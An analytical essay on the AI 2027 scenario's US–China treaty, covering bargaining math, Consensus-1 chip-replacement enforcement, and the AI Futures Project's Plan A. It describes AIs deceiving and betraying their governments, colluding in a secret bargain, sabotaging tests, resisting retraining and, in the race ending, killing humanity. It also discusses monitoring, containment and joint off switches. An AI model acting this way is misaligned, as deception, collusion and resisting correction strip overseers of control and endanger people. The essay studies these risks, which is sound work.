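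Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce their secret bargain. They write a public peace treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls a decoy, and plan a new AI, Consensus-1, to run on both countries' replacement chips. The treaty gives each country practically everything it wants, and its enforcement mechanism also enforces the secret bargain.

DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the decoy. Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate report of the whole discussion, but only after agreeing the terms. Both governments accept. The AIs have made a persuasive case that each country can verify the other's compliance, people are uneasy about the speed of AI progress, and the public favours a deal.

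In June the US wanted China to discover that DeepCent-2 was disloyal, but by July it benefits from that disloyalty and has good reason to keep quiet. In a footnote, AI 2027 considers whether the White House could still warn China by repeating the story under an AI lie detector. It answers that China wouldn't trust an American lie detector and that China's AIs could rig a Chinese one. That explains why a warning would probably fail, but leaves open whether the White House would want to give one.

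### How two AIs could calculate a split

AI 2027 gives no percentages for the division of space, saying only that the process "resembles a game-theoretic calculation". The best-known method of this kind is from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each side has a fallback value, which is what it expects to get without an agreement. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

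He showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It never leaves an agreement unused that would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- It treats two sides in identical positions identically.
- It doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its own gains.
- Removing options that the two sides wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to the result.

An example with invented numbers shows how Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 might use it. Suppose the resources in space are worth 100 points, a war would destroy 20 points' worth, and the winner would take the remaining 80. Suppose also that the American side would have an 80% chance of winning.

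The American side's fallback is 64 points (0.8 × 80), and the Chinese side's is 16 (0.2 × 80). If the American side gets *x* points in a deal, it gains *x* − 64 over its fallback. The Chinese side gets 100 − *x*, so it gains 84 − *x*. The product (*x* − 64)(84 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 74, so Safer-4 gets 74 points and DeepCent-2 gets 26. Each gains 10 points, half of what the war would have destroyed.

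The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show.

| American chance of winning | Points a war destroys | Fallback values (US, China) | Split (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 64, 16 | 74, 26 |
| 60% | 20 | 48, 32 | 58, 42 |
| 80% | 60 | 32, 8 | 62, 38 |

A more destructive war helps the weaker side, because the larger part of the deal is then a saving that the two share equally.

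The same method can include the value of replacing China's government. Suppose that replacing it is worth 6 points to Safer-4, that DeepCent-2 loses nothing from it, and that the fallbacks remain 64 and 16. The deal now creates 26 points of gains, or 13 for each side. DeepCent-2 gets 29 points of space, three more than before. Safer-4 gets 77 points, 71 from space and 6 from the change of government. The two AIs make roughly this trade in the story.

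The split in the follow-up scenario is much worse for humans. According to one commenter on the AI Futures Project's post, the Chinese AI gets up to 50% of space, Agent-4 gets up to 25%, and people get the rest. If the two misaligned AIs count as one side and a war again destroys 20 points, the American side would get 25 points if it had about a 19% chance of winning.

The example also omits a difference between DeepCent-2's fallback and China's. A Chinese victory would benefit DeepCent-2 only if it could then escape Chinese control. If China's leaders discovered before then that it was misaligned, they might switch it off. DeepCent-2 might therefore accept less than 26 points.

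A larger problem is that the two AIs have to agree roughly on who would win. If DeepCent-2 believed it had an even chance, its fallback would be worth 40 points. Safer-4 would still want at least 64, and no division of 100 points can satisfy both. Each AI therefore has to show how strong it is without weakening itself. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised this problem about the follow-up scenario, in which the misaligned AIs have to convince the American AI that they are as powerful as they claim while trying to hide the weapons of mass destruction that give them that power.

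### How AIs could make binding promises

In the game theory paper *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered computer programs that play a game for their owners and can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A program can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise betray it". If both owners choose this program, the two programs cooperate, and neither owner can gain by switching to a different one.

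Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended this work to agents with private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Revelation* (2023). Each agent can promise to reveal its information if, and only if, the other agent meets certain conditions. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, these agents can reach efficient agreements without a mediator. In principle, this could solve the problem of proving one's strength.

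Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 can't do this directly. They can't read each other, because China refused in June to share DeepCent-2's weights. Even if they had the weights, a huge neural network is much harder to understand than a one-line rule. Consensus-1 avoids the first problem, because both AIs help build it and neither has to share its own weights. The second problem remains unless the AIs can reliably predict what Consensus-1 will do.

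In his review for MIRI, Max Harms thought superintelligences in the race ending could probably design a successor that divided resources fairly. He also thought the United States and China might agree to an AI-assisted treaty in 2028 rather than 2029.

### What has to be true

The July 2028 treaty depends on several things besides the AIs' skill at bargaining. AI 2027 gives reasons for some and only asserts the others.

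| What must hold | Support in AI 2027 | Argued or asserted? |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries have a superintelligence by mid-2028 | Estimates of compute and research speed, plus the theft of Agent-2 | Argued |
| Safer-4 is loyal | A method for aligning Safer-2, which then helps to check its successor | Argued for Safer-2, largely asserted for Safer-4 |
| DeepCent-2 is disloyal and will trade | Haste and a lack of expertise explain its disloyalty | Disloyalty argued, goals asserted |
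| Governments rely on their AIs' advice | The AIs are persuasive and useful, and neither country wants to fall behind | Argued |
| Chinese leaders don't discover the betrayal | DeepCent-2 runs datacentre security and can sabotage tests | Partly argued |
| The public wants a deal | Americans dislike AI and fear the arms race | Mostly asserted |
| The White House keeps the secret | None | Asserted |

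One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought the follow-up scenario exaggerated governments' willingness to give up control of negotiations. Another thought officials would end up approving decisions they couldn't check. The second outcome is easy to imagine at the June summit, because the delegates are still in the room and nobody has to announce that an AI has taken over. A government would also expect to lose if it ignored good AI advice and its rival didn't.

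It's harder to believe that Chinese leaders would remain deceived. They know what happened with Agent-4, they suspected DeepCent-1 in January, and in June the Americans accused DeepCent-2 directly. A cautious government would become more suspicious when the same AI negotiated an excellent treaty a month later. DeepCent-2's best defence is that the accusation came from China's main rival.

The AIs may be partly responsible for the public's support for the treaty. In March 2028 most Americans want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is around −20%, but disliking AI isn't the same as wanting a treaty that puts a new AI in charge of enforcement. In May OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. This model has two months to influence opinion before the July negotiations, though the scenario doesn't connect its release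 with the treaty's popularity. AI 2027's only mention of the Chinese public is that people there celebrate the news.

The July conversation could leak, because several members of the Oversight Committee are rivals and they have staff. A whistleblower leaked the memo about Agent-4 only nine months earlier, and the opposition's presidential candidate spends September demanding more information about who controls the AIs. If the conversation did leak, DeepCent-2 could claim the Americans invented it, but Chinese officials would have another reason to investigate.

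### Almost the same treaty in the race ending

The race ending includes a very similar deal in 2029. The American AI there is Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 built to serve itself. In early 2028 DeepCent-2 realises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in the same position. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries rapidly arm.

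In 2029, after much debate with their AIs' help, the two governments agree to stop. The AIs propose to replace themselves with Consensus-1, which they design together and whose supposed goal is for both countries and everyone else to flourish. America replaces its chips in a ceremony under international monitoring, and China follows a similar procedure. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the two AIs that made it. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect almost everyone unnoticed. A chemical spray then activates them, and most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors.

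| | Slowdown ending, July 2028 | Race ending, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Public terms | A peace treaty, with new chips and a new AI | An end to the arms build-up, with new chips and a new AI |
| The AIs that negotiate | Safer-4, loyal to the Americans, and DeepCent-2, loyal to nobody | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both working against people |
| Who knows about the secret bargain | The White House and the two AIs | Only the AIs |
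| Outcome | China's government falls and people settle the solar system | Humanity dies out |

### Could anyone tell the two treaties apart?

Daily life would give people almost no clues about which ending they were in, because AI 2027 describes the economy in nearly identical sentences in both. In each ending, AIs in government handle job losses "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", growth is enormous, politicians become generous, and new medicines arrive every week.

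Waiting wouldn't help much either. In the race ending, people grow more confident with every week that passes without treachery, but Consensus-1 is waiting because delay improves its chances. A loyal AI and a patient disloyal one would behave equally well during that time, so someone who thought at the start that the two were equally likely should still think so a year later.

In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 tells the White House about the secret bargain, which nobody else could have found. This is an extra clue that Safer-4 is honest, but a disloyal AI could invent a bargain in which the Americans get most of the universe and report it to appear honest. The evidence for the bargain might be a few hints that only Safer-4 can interpret, in which case the White House would have to trust Safer-4 already to believe the report.

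The most useful evidence about Safer-4's loyalty comes from before the treaty. In the slowdown ending, researchers used Safer-2 to check Safer-3, which then designed Safer-4. In the race ending, they made only quick fixes to Agent-4. An inspector with access to the training records could see this difference, but it wouldn't prove that Safer-4 was loyal, since people could no longer follow the later steps themselves.

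People could also have asked Safer-2 to examine Consensus-1's design on computers that neither superintelligence had ever controlled, though nobody in the story does. Safer-2 might have missed a flaw in a system so much more advanced than itself, but two disloyal AIs would at least have had to get their design past an examiner whose thoughts people can read.

China has no equivalent of Safer-2. Its own AI betrays it in both endings, so what happens to its people depends on the American AI's goals.

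### The fall of China's government

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out across China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the effort, and its leaders realise that DeepCent-2 has betrayed them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and democratic elections follow. The AIs on both sides have been planning this for years, so Safer-4 presumably gave up the extra few percent. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

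The old Chinese government would have a strong legal complaint about the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows a state to reject a treaty if another negotiating state obtained its consent by fraud or by corrupting its representative. DeepCent-2 isn't formally a diplomat, and the Americans didn't start the deception, but DeepCent-2 steered China's side of the talks in return for a reward that the White House knew about. If a human negotiator had done this, China could probably have declared the treaty invalid. In the story, the complaint would achieve nothing because most of China's chips would be running Consensus-1 by then.

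Chinese readers objected to the politics of AI 2027 soon after its release. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from April 2025. In a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, many commenters complained of anti-China bias, and some suspected that the authors wanted to influence US policy. A few saw the story as a reason for Beijing to adopt a harder line with the US or to take Taiwan. The thread had only a few dozen replies, so it is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general.

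Other Chinese coverage avoided the subject. An article carried by two mainstream news sites removed everything about China from the timeline, and one video left out the 2030 protests. But the AI 2027 website was accessible in China without special software, and one personal blog described the Chinese AI's secret negotiations. Real Chinese officials could therefore read the ending before letting an AI negotiate for them, which makes the same deception less likely to work.

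The slowdown ending also makes the American AI the loyal one, so a good outcome for humanity coincides with an American victory. The story includes reasons for this, mainly OpenBrain's extra compute. But if a loyal Chinese AI had instead made a deal with a disloyal Safer-4 to help overthrow the US government, few Americans would call the ending hopeful, even if elections followed.

The best defence of the bargain is that Chinese leaders had already lost control of DeepCent-2 and had ignored an American warning in June. Refusing the offer would have left a hostile superintelligence inside China's armed forces, with war still possible. This is a good argument for giving DeepCent-2 concessions to keep the peace, but a weaker one for giving it more to bring down the Chinese government, which wasn't necessary to prevent a war.

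The AI Futures Project doesn't defend the deception. It calls the ending its best guess at how people might "muddle through", with the help of luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and not a plan to aim for. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the deal the group proposed in 2026 would have auditors from each country openly monitor the other's datacentres.

An appendix to AI 2027 also describes how the Oversight Committee could use its AIs to end democracy in the United States without violence, as they ended Communist rule in China. The committee could keep holding elections while the AIs shaped public opinion to match its wishes. The AI Futures Project thinks the committee could plausibly either keep its power or give it up. It thinks the members would probably have fought over this and settled it in 2028, two years before the coup in China, and that the public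 might not have known who won.

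## Replacing the chips: how the treaty is enforced

American and Chinese leaders accept the July 2028 treaty although each side expects the other to cheat. Under an ordinary arms-control treaty, a government that catches its rival cheating can protest, retaliate or withdraw. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design a stronger safeguard, an AI called Consensus-1 that itself enforces the treaty. Both countries agree to run it on most of their AI chips.

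### How the replacement works

Enforcing the treaty is Consensus-1's highest priority, ahead of any later order and any attempt to retrain it. The two AIs also design hardware that can run only Consensus-1, and chip factories switch to making it in August. Each country then swaps its old chips for new ones in stages, under international monitoring, so that both finish at about the same time. The AI Futures Project expects the whole process to take "several months".

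Enforcing the treaty doesn't require finding every chip. By 2028 AIs run factories and weapons in both countries, so most of a country's power depends on which AI its chips run. Once a large majority of chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against the AI running its own infrastructure. Secret datacentres would also be risky, because Consensus-1 would be working throughout the cheating country and would have a duty to find and expose them.

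An appendix to AI 2027 concludes that this "eliminates the need for trust or goodwill on either side". In its example, a country breaks the treaty when both sides are 30% of the way through replacing their chips. It then has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1 and all of its rival's infrastructure at the same time.

### Breaking the treaty partway through

The compute shares of December 2027 give a rough test of this example. OpenBrain has 50% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent has 10%. Suppose compute measures power, both countries have replaced the same share of their chips, and Consensus-1 turns every new chip against whichever government breaks the treaty.

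| Share replaced | If the US breaks the treaty: compute for and against it | If China breaks the treaty: compute for and against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 10 | 10 against 50 |
| 20% | 40 against 20 | 8 against 52 |
| 30% | 35 against 25 | 7 against 53 |
| 40% | 30 against 30 | 6 against 54 |
| 50% | 25 against 35 | 5 against 55 |
| 70% | 15 against 45 | 3 against 57 |

With 30% of chips replaced, the treaty in this example can't yet be enforced against the stronger side. The United States would keep 35 points of compute and face 25, made up of 15 points from its own replaced chips and China's 10. The two totals become equal at 40%. China never has enough compute to win, whether or not it has replaced any chips.

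More generally, if the stronger side has a share *A* and the weaker side a share *B*, the balance tips when the share replaced reaches (*A* − *B*) / 2*A*. This is zero for two equal sides and cannot exceed one half, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. With those shares, the balance would tip when 46% had been replaced.

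China is therefore most at risk early in the process, though no worse off than it was without a treaty. The American advantage is 40 points before the first swap and shrinks by a point with every 1% of the chips replaced, so an American president who meant to break the treaty would do best to break it immediately. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, except that the United States is now the side whose relative power is declining.

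By the same arithmetic, having the United States replace its chips first seems better than having both countries replace theirs at an equal pace. The United States' gain from breaking the treaty depends on how many of its own chips it has replaced, not on China's progress. If the United States replaced 40% of its chips before China replaced any, China still couldn't win by attacking, since it would have 10 points against 50. This schedule would give Beijing the reassurance it needs while requiring Washington to give up little, provided that Consensus-1 works as intended.

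### Compute and power

The weakest assumption is that compute is a good measure of power. A government still controls the buildings and the electricity. If the President wanted to break the treaty at 30%, he might first cut the power to every datacentre that ran Consensus-1, leaving the United States with 35 points against China's 10. In the race ending, the AI Futures Project writes that people could probably still have pulled the plug on Agent-5 in December 2027. In May 2028 the robot army is still much smaller than the human armies. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, which take very little compute to use.

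Consensus-1 can deter a government only if it already does work that the government can't interrupt, such as running air defences or the robots that guard a power station. The AI Futures Project partly deals with this by noting in a footnote that the two countries can replace their most important chips first, so that a country would lose a lot by breaking the treaty even early on. If the first 20% of chips did 40% of the work that matters in a war, the balance would tip once 20% of chips had been replaced. Faster chips would help too. If each new chip did twice the work of the one it replaced, the balance would tip at 25%.

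But each government would then have to hand over its most sensitive systems at the start, before Consensus-1 has any record of good behaviour. Each government would also have to tell its rival which systems those are, or let Consensus-1 work it out.

### Is "several months" realistic?

Chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, count as 2.3 million H100s. The count uses published specifications and doesn't subtract retired chips. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

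Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents and estimated that the stock had tripled that year, which implies that factories made about 13 million in 2025. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) had predicted a similar stock of 18 million by the end of 2025. For the end of 2027, a few months before the treaty, he predicted 100 million, with 60 million of those made during 2027.

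The table shows how long it would take to replace these stocks if every factory made nothing but treaty chips and output stayed constant.

| | Stock (millions of H100 equivalents) | Yearly output (millions) | Time to replace 40% | Time to replace everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world at the end of 2025 | 20 | 13 | 7 months | 18 months |
| The world at the end of 2027, as Dean forecast | 100 | 60 | 8 months | 20 months |
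| OpenBrain and DeepCent only, end of 2027 | 60 | 60 | 5 months | 12 months |

These times are shorter if output keeps growing fast. If the stock kept tripling every year, factories would need less than eight months to make as much compute as the world already had, and less than four to make 40% of it. So the number of chips needed is not a serious objection to the story's schedule. In October, three months after the treaty, the new chips are "a significant minority of the total". That is consistent with Dean's 2027 rate, at which three months of output would be 15 million, a quarter of what OpenBrain and DeepCent have.

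However, this leaves time only for production, and someone has to design the chip first. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and more if engineers start from scratch. Google's TPU generations came 15 to 27 months apart.

AI has already begun to speed up chip development. In June 2026 OpenAI presented its first chip, Jalapeño, and said that its own models had helped take it from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. OpenAI believed this was the fastest such project for a high-performance chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted about 16 months to tape-out, starting from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. OpenAI was still testing the chip when it announced it, and planned to start serving customers with it later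 in the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). That would make at least two years from the first hire to the first customer.

Making the chips is also slow. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence and typically spends about three months in the factory. At that speed, a factory that started making treaty chips on 1 August would deliver the first ones in November, but they are already common in the October chapter.

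Installation is a smaller problem. Epoch AI noted that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. The buildings and power lines would already be there, and Dean expected 2027 chips to need less than half as much power as 2023 chips for the same work.

### What superintelligent managers can speed up

At the usual speed, the two countries would need about a year to design the chip, three months to make the first batch and another five months to reach 40%. For most of those 20 months, the United States could break the treaty and expect to win. The story's schedule depends on superintelligent AIs shortening this to a few months.

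The AIs could probably save the most time on design. In April 2028 OpenBrain has almost a million AI researchers working at 40 times human speed, so each does a year of thinking in nine days. They could also have started before July, because engineers in both countries had been working on enforcement hardware since at least December 2027.

Factories are harder. The only factory speed-up AI 2027 gives is for car factories, which AIs convert to robot production about five times as fast as countries converted their industries in the Second World War. The AIs watch every worker through a camera and call every supplier. The AI Futures Project calls the fivefold figure a reasonable but very uncertain guess. It mentions a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge datacentre in about a tenth of the normal time, but takes this "with a massive grain of salt".

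In one way a chip factory is easier to convert than a car factory, because one that already makes AI chips can keep its machines and mainly needs new photomasks, the stencils that print a design onto silicon. But even a very clever manager can't speed up a chemical process much. Dean also found that the limits on output were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the memory itself. Raising those limits takes new equipment, which other factories have to build. The AIs could avoid that by accepting the existing rate of output and replacing the most important chips first.

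A country can also switch off its old chips, which is quicker and needs no speed-up. This raises the proportion of working chips that run Consensus-1, which is the proportion that matters. The treaty in the AI Futures Project's later scenario relies on this method. In the slowdown ending, the two governments keep their old chips running, which protects their economies but delays when the treaty becomes self-enforcing.

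China would also struggle to make enough replacement chips itself. Its share of about 5% would have come to roughly a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei shipped 132,000 in the last quarter of that year, by Voronoi's count, and at that rate would take almost two years to replace the stock. To keep pace, China would have to accept chips from TSMC in Taiwan or from factories abroad. Chinese officials who suspected a backdoor in Nvidia's H20 would have far more reason to worry about a chip that controls what their army's computers may do.

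### Can a chip be limited to one AI?

Limiting a chip to approved software is an old idea. With "secure boot", a chip checks a program's digital signature and runs the program only if the chip's maker has signed it. Game consoles do this, and hackers have repeatedly found ways around it. Baker and colleagues included tamper-proof, "compliance-locked" AI chips among their options for verifying a treaty, and noted that some of the security features these chips need are already common. They also warned of severe security challenges, because a state may not trust the companies that supply the chips.

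A government that owns the chip and has its own superintelligence would be a much stronger attacker than a console faces. If only one government held the key that signs approved software, it could also approve a different AI. To prevent this, the designers could split the key so that both governments had to sign, or destroy it after signing Consensus-1 so that nobody could approve anything else.

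They could go further and build Consensus-1's weights into the circuits. This would be very hard to get around, but correcting a mistake would require making new chips. Chip designers today want the opposite, because a chip that runs only this year's model may be useless next year. OpenAI, for example, described Jalapeño as able to support changing model architectures.

AI 2027 isn't consistent about how strict the limit is. In July the new hardware can run only Consensus-1, but in August the factories are making chips that run only "treaty-compliant AIs". In 2029 Americans are asking Safer-∞, a descendant of Safer-4, for advice, so AIs other than Consensus-1 are evidently still running. The looser limit is more practical for an economy that uses AI everywhere, but someone, presumably Consensus-1, would have to decide which AIs comply. Each decision would give a government another chance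 to get a disguised model approved.

### What each side still has to trust

Once the balance has shifted from the old chips to the new ones, the two governments no longer need to trust each other's intentions, but they do have to trust the design. The appendix argues that a company able to make a superintelligence follow a spec, the document that sets out a model's goals and rules, could also make one follow a treaty. It says this is impossible today but will be easy once researchers have solved alignment for superintelligences.

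In July 2028 neither government can check the design for itself. China's contribution comes from the disloyal DeepCent-2, and the Americans have to trust what Safer-4 tells them. Each government would also need to confirm that the factories had made the chip it agreed to, which engineers in 2026 had no reliable way to do.

Even a perfectly obedient Consensus-1 would have to interpret the treaty. Treaties contain vague words, as specs do, but a company can rewrite its spec when a model takes it too literally. Governments usually argue over what a treaty means, and many treaties let them withdraw. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. In the story, the July 2028 treaty has no such provision. AI 2027 also describes no court or official who could overrule Consensus-1 if it decided that a new medical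 laboratory was a weapons programme.

### If Consensus-1 is misaligned

The remedies that worked on Agent-4 would mostly be unavailable against Consensus-1. OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down and went back to older models, but the new chips won't run an older model, and Consensus-1 is designed to resist retraining.

The treaty becomes enforceable at about the same time as a mistake in it becomes irreversible, because the defection arithmetic also applies to attempts to correct a mistake. Suppose American researchers discover a dangerous flaw in Consensus-1 and Chinese leaders don't believe them. If the United States tries to stop the replacement, Consensus-1 will treat this as a breach, and the United States can win only if fewer than 40% of the chips run Consensus-1. If both governments agree that there is a flaw, they can win together until half the chips run it.

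Replacing the chips quickly protects each side from the other but leaves less time to find a flaw. The two governments could pause after replacing 20% or 30% of the chips and test Consensus-1 for a year, but the United States could still break the treaty in that time, and a patient misaligned AI would behave well during the test anyway.

A joint off switch would be a better safeguard. If Consensus-1 shut down only when both governments turned a key, neither could shut it down alone to escape the treaty, so it would still deter cheating. The governments could also store some of the old chips under seals that need both governments' consent to open. The switch wouldn't help in the race ending, where both governments trust their AIs until it is too late, but it might help if people noticed a problem in time.

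Nobody in the story proposes a way for the two governments to switch off Consensus-1 together, and the two AIs have a reason not to. Consensus-1 also enforces the AIs' secret bargain, so if the governments could switch it off, they could cancel that bargain too.

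## The deal the same authors proposed in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a second scenario, built around a different US–China deal. In the announcement, *AI 2040*, its authors write that the scenario describes what should happen, not what will, though they think it "plausible enough to aim for". In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

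In Plan A, the authors have the United States make only good decisions. They have other countries act as they think those countries really would, and China cheats when it has reason to. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained this rule on Astral Codex Ten. Doubts that an American president would ever propose such a deal are a reason to think the story unlikely, but they don't show a flaw in its logic. Doubts about China's behaviour are more damaging, since the authors tried to make that part realistic.

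They also sketch four alternatives, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time. In Plan C it spends its lead on safety, roughly as in AI 2027's slowdown ending, so the July 2028 treaty results from a strategy they advise against. Plan D is the race, and Plan S shuts AI development down completely.

### How the deal works

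In Plan A, a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it can't control AI while the race goes on. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new president proposes that the United States and China regulate AI together. China agrees, and the controls are ready in 2030, about when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

Under the deal, the two governments first order the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check. They find the chips already in use by looking for very large datacentres and going through the makers' sales records. Then they move nearly all of these chips to licensed sites, called whitesites, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's monitoring devices.

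At first, nobody may train new models. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on how capable the AIs can be, and both countries raise that limit at the same time. The existing companies still build and sell the models. In the mid-2030s, the limit stops rising at about the level of the best human experts, and a huge number of AIs at that level work on alignment for years.

These AIs might themselves be misaligned, so the plan relies on containing them. The datacentres' connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious. The authors think this could contain AIs as capable as human experts, but not a superintelligence. If researchers can't solve alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely.

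In the July interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles: slow AI research down, publish it, spread AI widely and keep the changes reversible. He included the last because the world's stock of chips keeps growing during the deal, which would make a new race much faster if the deal broke down. So each country puts its new datacentres where its rival can easily destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted message. The authors call this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

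Plan A's slowdown would still feel very fast. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while the government pays everyone a dividend. The two countries have to limit economic growth as well as AI. If two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years, and that country could easily win an arms race.

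### The estimates and where they come from

These are the authors' main estimates as of July 2026.

| Estimate | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI chips that the governments could trace | 98.5% | The size of the datacentres, plus sales records |
| Time until monitoring devices are ready | 1–2 years | A review of technology close to completion |
| Time before a hidden project could win | More than 10 years | A model of AI progress with few chips |
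| Chance that Plan A or something like it happens | 5–20% | Judgement |
| Chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A | About 15% | Kokotajlo's judgement |

In the interview, Kokotajlo used a round figure of 99% for the share of AI compute in large datacentres that countries could declare. He thought the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new datacentre.

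One to two years is much shorter than the five years that Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025. Part of the reason may be that Plan A's first devices have a simpler task, since they only need to show that a datacentre is running existing models and not training new ones.

One reader asked the AI Futures Project why it estimated that a hidden project would take more than ten years to do the last year or so of work before superintelligence. One of the authors replied that the project would have too few chips. In the story, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. The hidden Chinese project has about 500,000, or 0.5% of the number used for research.

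AI 2027's appendix uses a simple rule that research speed is proportional to compute. Under that rule, this project would need 200 years to do a year's work. If speed instead rises with the square root of compute, it would need 14 years. The reader had worked out from the story that the hidden project would succeed in about 2044, 14 years after the pause begins. The match with the square-root rule is partly luck, because the authors' model is more detailed than either rule and allows for research that leaks to the hidden project. Still, the authors are now far more cautious about hidden chips than they were in 2025.

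The 1.5% of chips that nobody can trace would also be a bigger problem for China than for the United States. Just before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%, according to Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If each country hid 1.5% of its own chips, the United States would have 2.4 million hidden chips and China would have 240,000.

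The last two rows of the table together give a 4–17% chance that the world gets something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compared the plan to Russian roulette, where the odds of dying are about the same as his 15% estimate. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

### How it differs from the July 2028 treaty

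| | July 2028 treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After both countries have a superintelligence | Before either has one |
| Who negotiates | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Presidents and officials |
| What triggers it | A secret offer from DeepCent-2 | Alarming new models and an election about AI |
| What it limits | Which AIs the new chips can run | Chip sales, training, AI capability and economic growth |
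| How each side checks | International monitoring of the chip replacement, then Consensus-1 | Auditors, sales records, monitoring devices and published research |
| Who enforces it | Consensus-1 | The two governments |
| What happens on a breach | The cheater has to fight the AI in its own infrastructure | Each side destroys the other's new datacentres |
| What stays secret | The division of space and the plan to bring down China's government | Customers' use of AI, and the models' weights |

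Plan A drops the assumptions that made the July 2028 treaty look most like a lucky accident. It doesn't need a loyal American superintelligence, a disloyal Chinese one that wants to trade, or Chinese leaders who fail to notice. It also allows far more time for alignment than the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain builds Safer-2 in about three months. When his interviewer asked why developers couldn't fix such problems in a month or two, Kokotajlo said that expecting to do it even in three was crazy. He thought it would probably take more than a year, and he wasn't sure that a decade would be enough.

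They kept the assumptions about technology: superintelligence arrives by about 2030 if nobody intervenes, progress depends mainly on chips, and the United States is ahead. They also still expect each side to cheat if it can, so the deal has to work without trust.

Later in Plan A, voters and politicians rely on AI forecasters to judge policies, which the authors hope will make governments wiser. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs control of nuclear weapons and anything else that could wreck the deal, though human governments still make ordinary policy. Different countries' AIs may have different values by then, and Alexander expects them to settle any conflicts through bargaining that people can't follow. Plan A ends with something like the arrangement of July 2028, but after a decade of preparation.

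### Why China would agree

Plan A argues that Chinese leaders would have many of the same worries as American ones. AI would be moving too fast and disrupting society, and nobody could rule out extinction. China would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Under the plan, China's share of the world's working compute rises from 8% to 20% by 2040, while America's falls from 80% to 35%. Published research would close most of the knowledge gap between the two countries.

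Kokotajlo's historical model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies and continued to spy on each other, but their officials constantly discussed who would attack where and who would send supplies. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials working together like this, instead of signing a treaty and going home. The AI dialogue the two governments set up in 2026 is a very small start by comparison.

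One critic doubted that China would see any need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in areas such as batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity production. A confident, rising country might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would seriously weaken the argument, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

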